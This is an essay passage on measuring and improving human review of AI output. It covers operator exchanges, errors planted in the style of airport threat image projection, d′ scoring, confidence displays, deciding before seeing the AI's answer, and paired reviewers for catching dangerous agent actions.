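Fixed tasks seem the best choice for comparing verdicts, since the experts need to see the same evidence. An organizer could make these tasks somewhat more realistic by drawing them at random from both experts' recent work. Recording only the time taken is not enough. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their code, or the amount of documentation and testing, differed depending on whether they had used AI. Others found it hard to say how long a task took because they did unrelated work while the agent ran.

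Both experts should also write down beforehand how likely the system is to succeed at each task. If their predictions match, they disagree only about which tasks matter. If the sceptic predicts 6 successes in 20 tasks, the enthusiast predicts 16 and the system achieves 11, both are wrong by 5. Written predictions also make it harder to explain away an unwelcome result.

Researchers can also standardize the AI's output. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial in which reviewers of scientific papers first complete and lock a review without AI. Some then reconsider the paper with AI feedback, while others continue unaided for the same length of time. Everyone in the AI group who reviews the same paper will get identical feedback, so differences in prompting can't explain differences in opinion. But the reviewers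 can't question the AI, so the trial won't show what a skilled user could get out of the AI.

### Exchanging operators

A sceptic and an enthusiast can find out whether their tasks or their skills divide them by running each other's tasks. Suppose each of them runs 20 tasks from their own project and 20 from the other's, with these invented success rates:

| | Enthusiast's tasks | Sceptic's tasks |
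|---|---|---|
| Enthusiast operates | 90% | 45% |
| Sceptic operates | 80% | 35% |

Before the exchange, the experts knew only the 90% and the 35%. With the other two figures, they could attribute 45 points of the 55-point gap to the tasks and 10 to the operator. Because there were so few tasks, each of these differences has a margin of error of about 19 points, so the experts could be confident that the tasks mattered but not that the operator did.

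The exchange is unfair if the enthusiast doesn't understand the sceptic's project. The person who knows the project should therefore write the brief and answer questions, but leave the prompting to the visitor. This takes two experts' time, which may be why nobody seems to have published such an exchange. The time would be well spent if a hospital or government agency were about to make a large purchase on the advice of one of the two experts.

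### Planted errors

Reviewers who approve a bad action may never learn that they missed it. Airports address the same problem with threat image projection, which inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and find out at once whether it was planted. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that screeners also get a message when they miss a planted image.

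In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who caught more planted images also caught more of the real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. Screeners with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing such a test.

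It takes many planted images to measure one person. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in screeners' scores reflected real differences between them and the rest was chance. For a test with reliability r, a version k times as long has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Raising the figure from 0.7 to 0.9 takes nearly four times as many images. If errors were planted at the airport's target rate of 2.9%, a programmer who reviews 50 agent actions a day would need 69 working days to see even 100 of them, and the model might have changed by then.

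Planted errors also become less able to distinguish between reviewers over time. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189 over the four years, as more screeners scored close to the maximum. They may have become more skilled or come to recognize the images. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that about one in six images contained a threat at an unnatural angle to the other items, which made it easier to spot. They estimated that correcting the angles would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

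Errors that make a useful test are also hard to write for documents. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test of AI reviewers with 100 errors planted across psychology papers. The first set of errors was so easy to find that the test was useless. Making the errors harder required deleting text, so that a reviewer had to notice that something important was missing.

The airport's data have no usable false alarm rate, and a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect hit rate. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, therefore recommend testing people on clean cases too and calculating

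d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 44% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of clean cases has a d′ of 1.13. One who catches 70% and wrongly flags 28% has a d′ of 1.11. They are about equally good at recognizing errors, and the second is simply more suspicious. With 100 errors and 100 clean cases each, two reviewers' scores would have to differ by roughly 0.7 before the difference meant much.

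The 44% and 10% are real results from a test by Dong and colleagues. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on their own, then saw the AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had changed by at least two points on a five-point scale. The experts knew the AI could be wrong but not that anyone had planted errors. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones.

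That test measured how well experts catch errors, but not whether planting errors makes them better at it. The evidence on whether planting helps comes mostly from laboratory experiments in which people search for rare targets. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students looking for rare letters found 75.6% of them when the researchers planted additional letters, compared with 68.0% when they didn't. In another, planting one letter didn't help people find a different one. Planting false citations in AI reports may therefore not help a reviewer spot a destructive command.

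The improvement may also come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated two ways of screening for breast cancer. Either two people checked each image, or one person checked it after enough targets had been planted in the set to raise their frequency from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the planted targets increased both hits and false alarms but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell images with targets from those without. Like a warning about over-reliance, this effect would mainly help reviewers who trust the system too much.

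Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined results from 29 publications and found that rarity made people more reluctant to report a target when they got feedback after every item. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Telling reviewers how they did on planted errors is probably better than confirming each harmless approval.

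### Showing confidence and deciding first

Another approach is to improve each judgement as the reviewer makes it. If a system is good at one task and bad at a similar one, a confidence score could show reviewers where to be careful. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, low scores made people trust the AI less, agree with it less and take longer. High scores made their performance slightly worse, probably because they checked less.

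People can learn to interpret a misleading confidence score. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) gradually corrected for AI that was overconfident or underconfident, and even for AI that was more often wrong when it was more confident. This took repeated trials, so an expert whose model changes every few months may have to start again. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence barely predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%.

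Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate, as *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), a new screen for reviewing an agent's work similarly helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. The format also matters, and in *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, radiologists did best when a language model showed its reasoning step by step, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

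Steps such as asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer reduce over-reliance on AI in single decisions more reliably than explanations do, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But it also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such steps failed. *Who Does What?* (2026) mentions research in which such steps made automation bias worse. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the most effective steps also tend to annoy people, so busy reviewers may look for ways to skip them.

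Deciding first can also make people stick to a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each extra point of confidence in the first answer went with 42% lower odds of adopting conflicting AI advice. At that rate, if one person has a 50% chance of switching, someone two points more confident has about a 25% chance. This reluctance to switch is useful when the first answer is right. The experts in the video study revised only 17% of their ratings after seeing correct AI ratings and 21% after seeing planted errors. Their average error still fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points where the AI's ratings had no planted errors, but no comparison group rated the videos twice without AI.

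Sceptics may need a different remedy. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), explanations supporting the AI's answer reduced under-reliance when people saw them only at moments of low trust. In one set of tasks, showing them all the time made under-reliance worse, perhaps because people also saw more misleading explanations. To time explanations this way at work, a system would need to detect when someone's trust was low.

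### Sharing performance records

People who stop using a system could still learn from colleagues' results, which ought to weaken the hot stove effect. Gao and Lee, in *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance*, tested this idea in 2006 with 24 engineering students, who forecast demand for a product 75 times. Each time, a student made a forecast, chose one of two forecasting models to consult, and then gave a final answer. Half of the students also saw the forecast of the model that another user had chosen. (The other user was a computer program that alternated between the models.)

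Sharing had no significant effect on the students' trust, their choice of the more reliable model or the accuracy of their final forecasts. It made some of them follow the models less, especially early on when demand was changing sharply. The students chose the better model about two-thirds of the time, so the other user's forecast often came from the worse one. In interviews afterwards, they said these failures had made them realize how wrong the models could be.

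Greater caution didn't help, because the students were already too cautious. Their final forecasts were 86% accurate on average, but would have been 95% accurate if the students had always chosen the better model and followed it completely. Gao and Lee conclude that shared records may help users who trust a system too much but not those who trust it too little. That is plausible, but they didn't compare the two kinds of users, and 24 students are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

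The students saw individual forecasts, which made failures stand out. A team would probably do better to share the success rate and number of attempts for each type of task. A sceptic learns more from "41 of 45 findings pointed to a real problem" than from seeing only the four that didn't.

### Repeating the tests

These results can go out of date when a company releases a new model. An organization could repeat its shared tasks after every major release and at fixed intervals in between, since products also change without an announcement. Some tasks should stay the same so that results are comparable, and others should be new in case the old ones have become too easy or have leaked into the model's training data.

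Reviewers need retesting as well. Gan and Gan cite a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After hospitals introduced AI, doctors found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so the patients or the doctors' effort may have changed too. But a reviewer who was good at catching errors before AI arrived may not stay good at it, so Gan and Gan recommend testing people both with and without automated help.

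Testing reviewers often makes it harder to test them precisely. A team that needs 14 weeks to collect enough planted errors can't measure each reviewer again for every release. It could pool the results for the whole team and individually test only the people whose mistakes would do the most harm.

### When to keep disagreement

Once experts have the same evidence, some disagreement will remain, and it can be useful. Take the trusting and distrustful reviewers from the signal detection example, who see 1,000 actions, five of them dangerous. Both see the same evidence, so the distrustful reviewer stops everything the trusting one stops, and more. Suppose a third reviewer, with more time and better information, settles their disagreements and gets 90% of them right:

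| Arrangement | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting reviewer alone | 14% | 15 |
| Distrustful reviewer alone | 60% | 199 |
| Both, with a third for disagreements | 55% | 33 |

The pair catches slightly fewer dangerous actions than the distrustful reviewer alone but blocks far fewer harmless ones. The third reviewer has to examine 186 actions instead of 1,000. Breast screening in the Australian state of Victoria uses a similar system, in which two radiologists read each mammogram and a third decides when they disagree, although the programme doesn't choose pairs for their different thresholds.

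This arrangement can't catch the 40% of dangerous actions that both reviewers approve. Catching those takes someone who notices different things, and a more or less suspicious reviewer won't necessarily do that. In the video study, all 12 experts accepted a biology lesson that placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge. Another expert with the same gap in knowledge wouldn't have helped, but the AI caught the mistake.

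Reviewers often make the same errors. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which partners searching an image tended to miss the same targets, though *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the evidence on paired searching as mixed. Seeing the same AI output may increase the overlap. Agreement among the video experts rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's ratings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some of that rise may reflect better judgement, but the experts had also all read the same comments. Reviewers should therefore record their opinions before they see the AI's or each other's.

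A team can measure how much two reviewers' blind spots overlap by giving both the same 100 planted errors. If each misses 40 and their misses are independent, about 16 errors should get past both. If 35 get past both, the second reviewer catches only five errors that the first missed, and the team would do better to replace one of them with someone from a different field or with a different kind of automated check.
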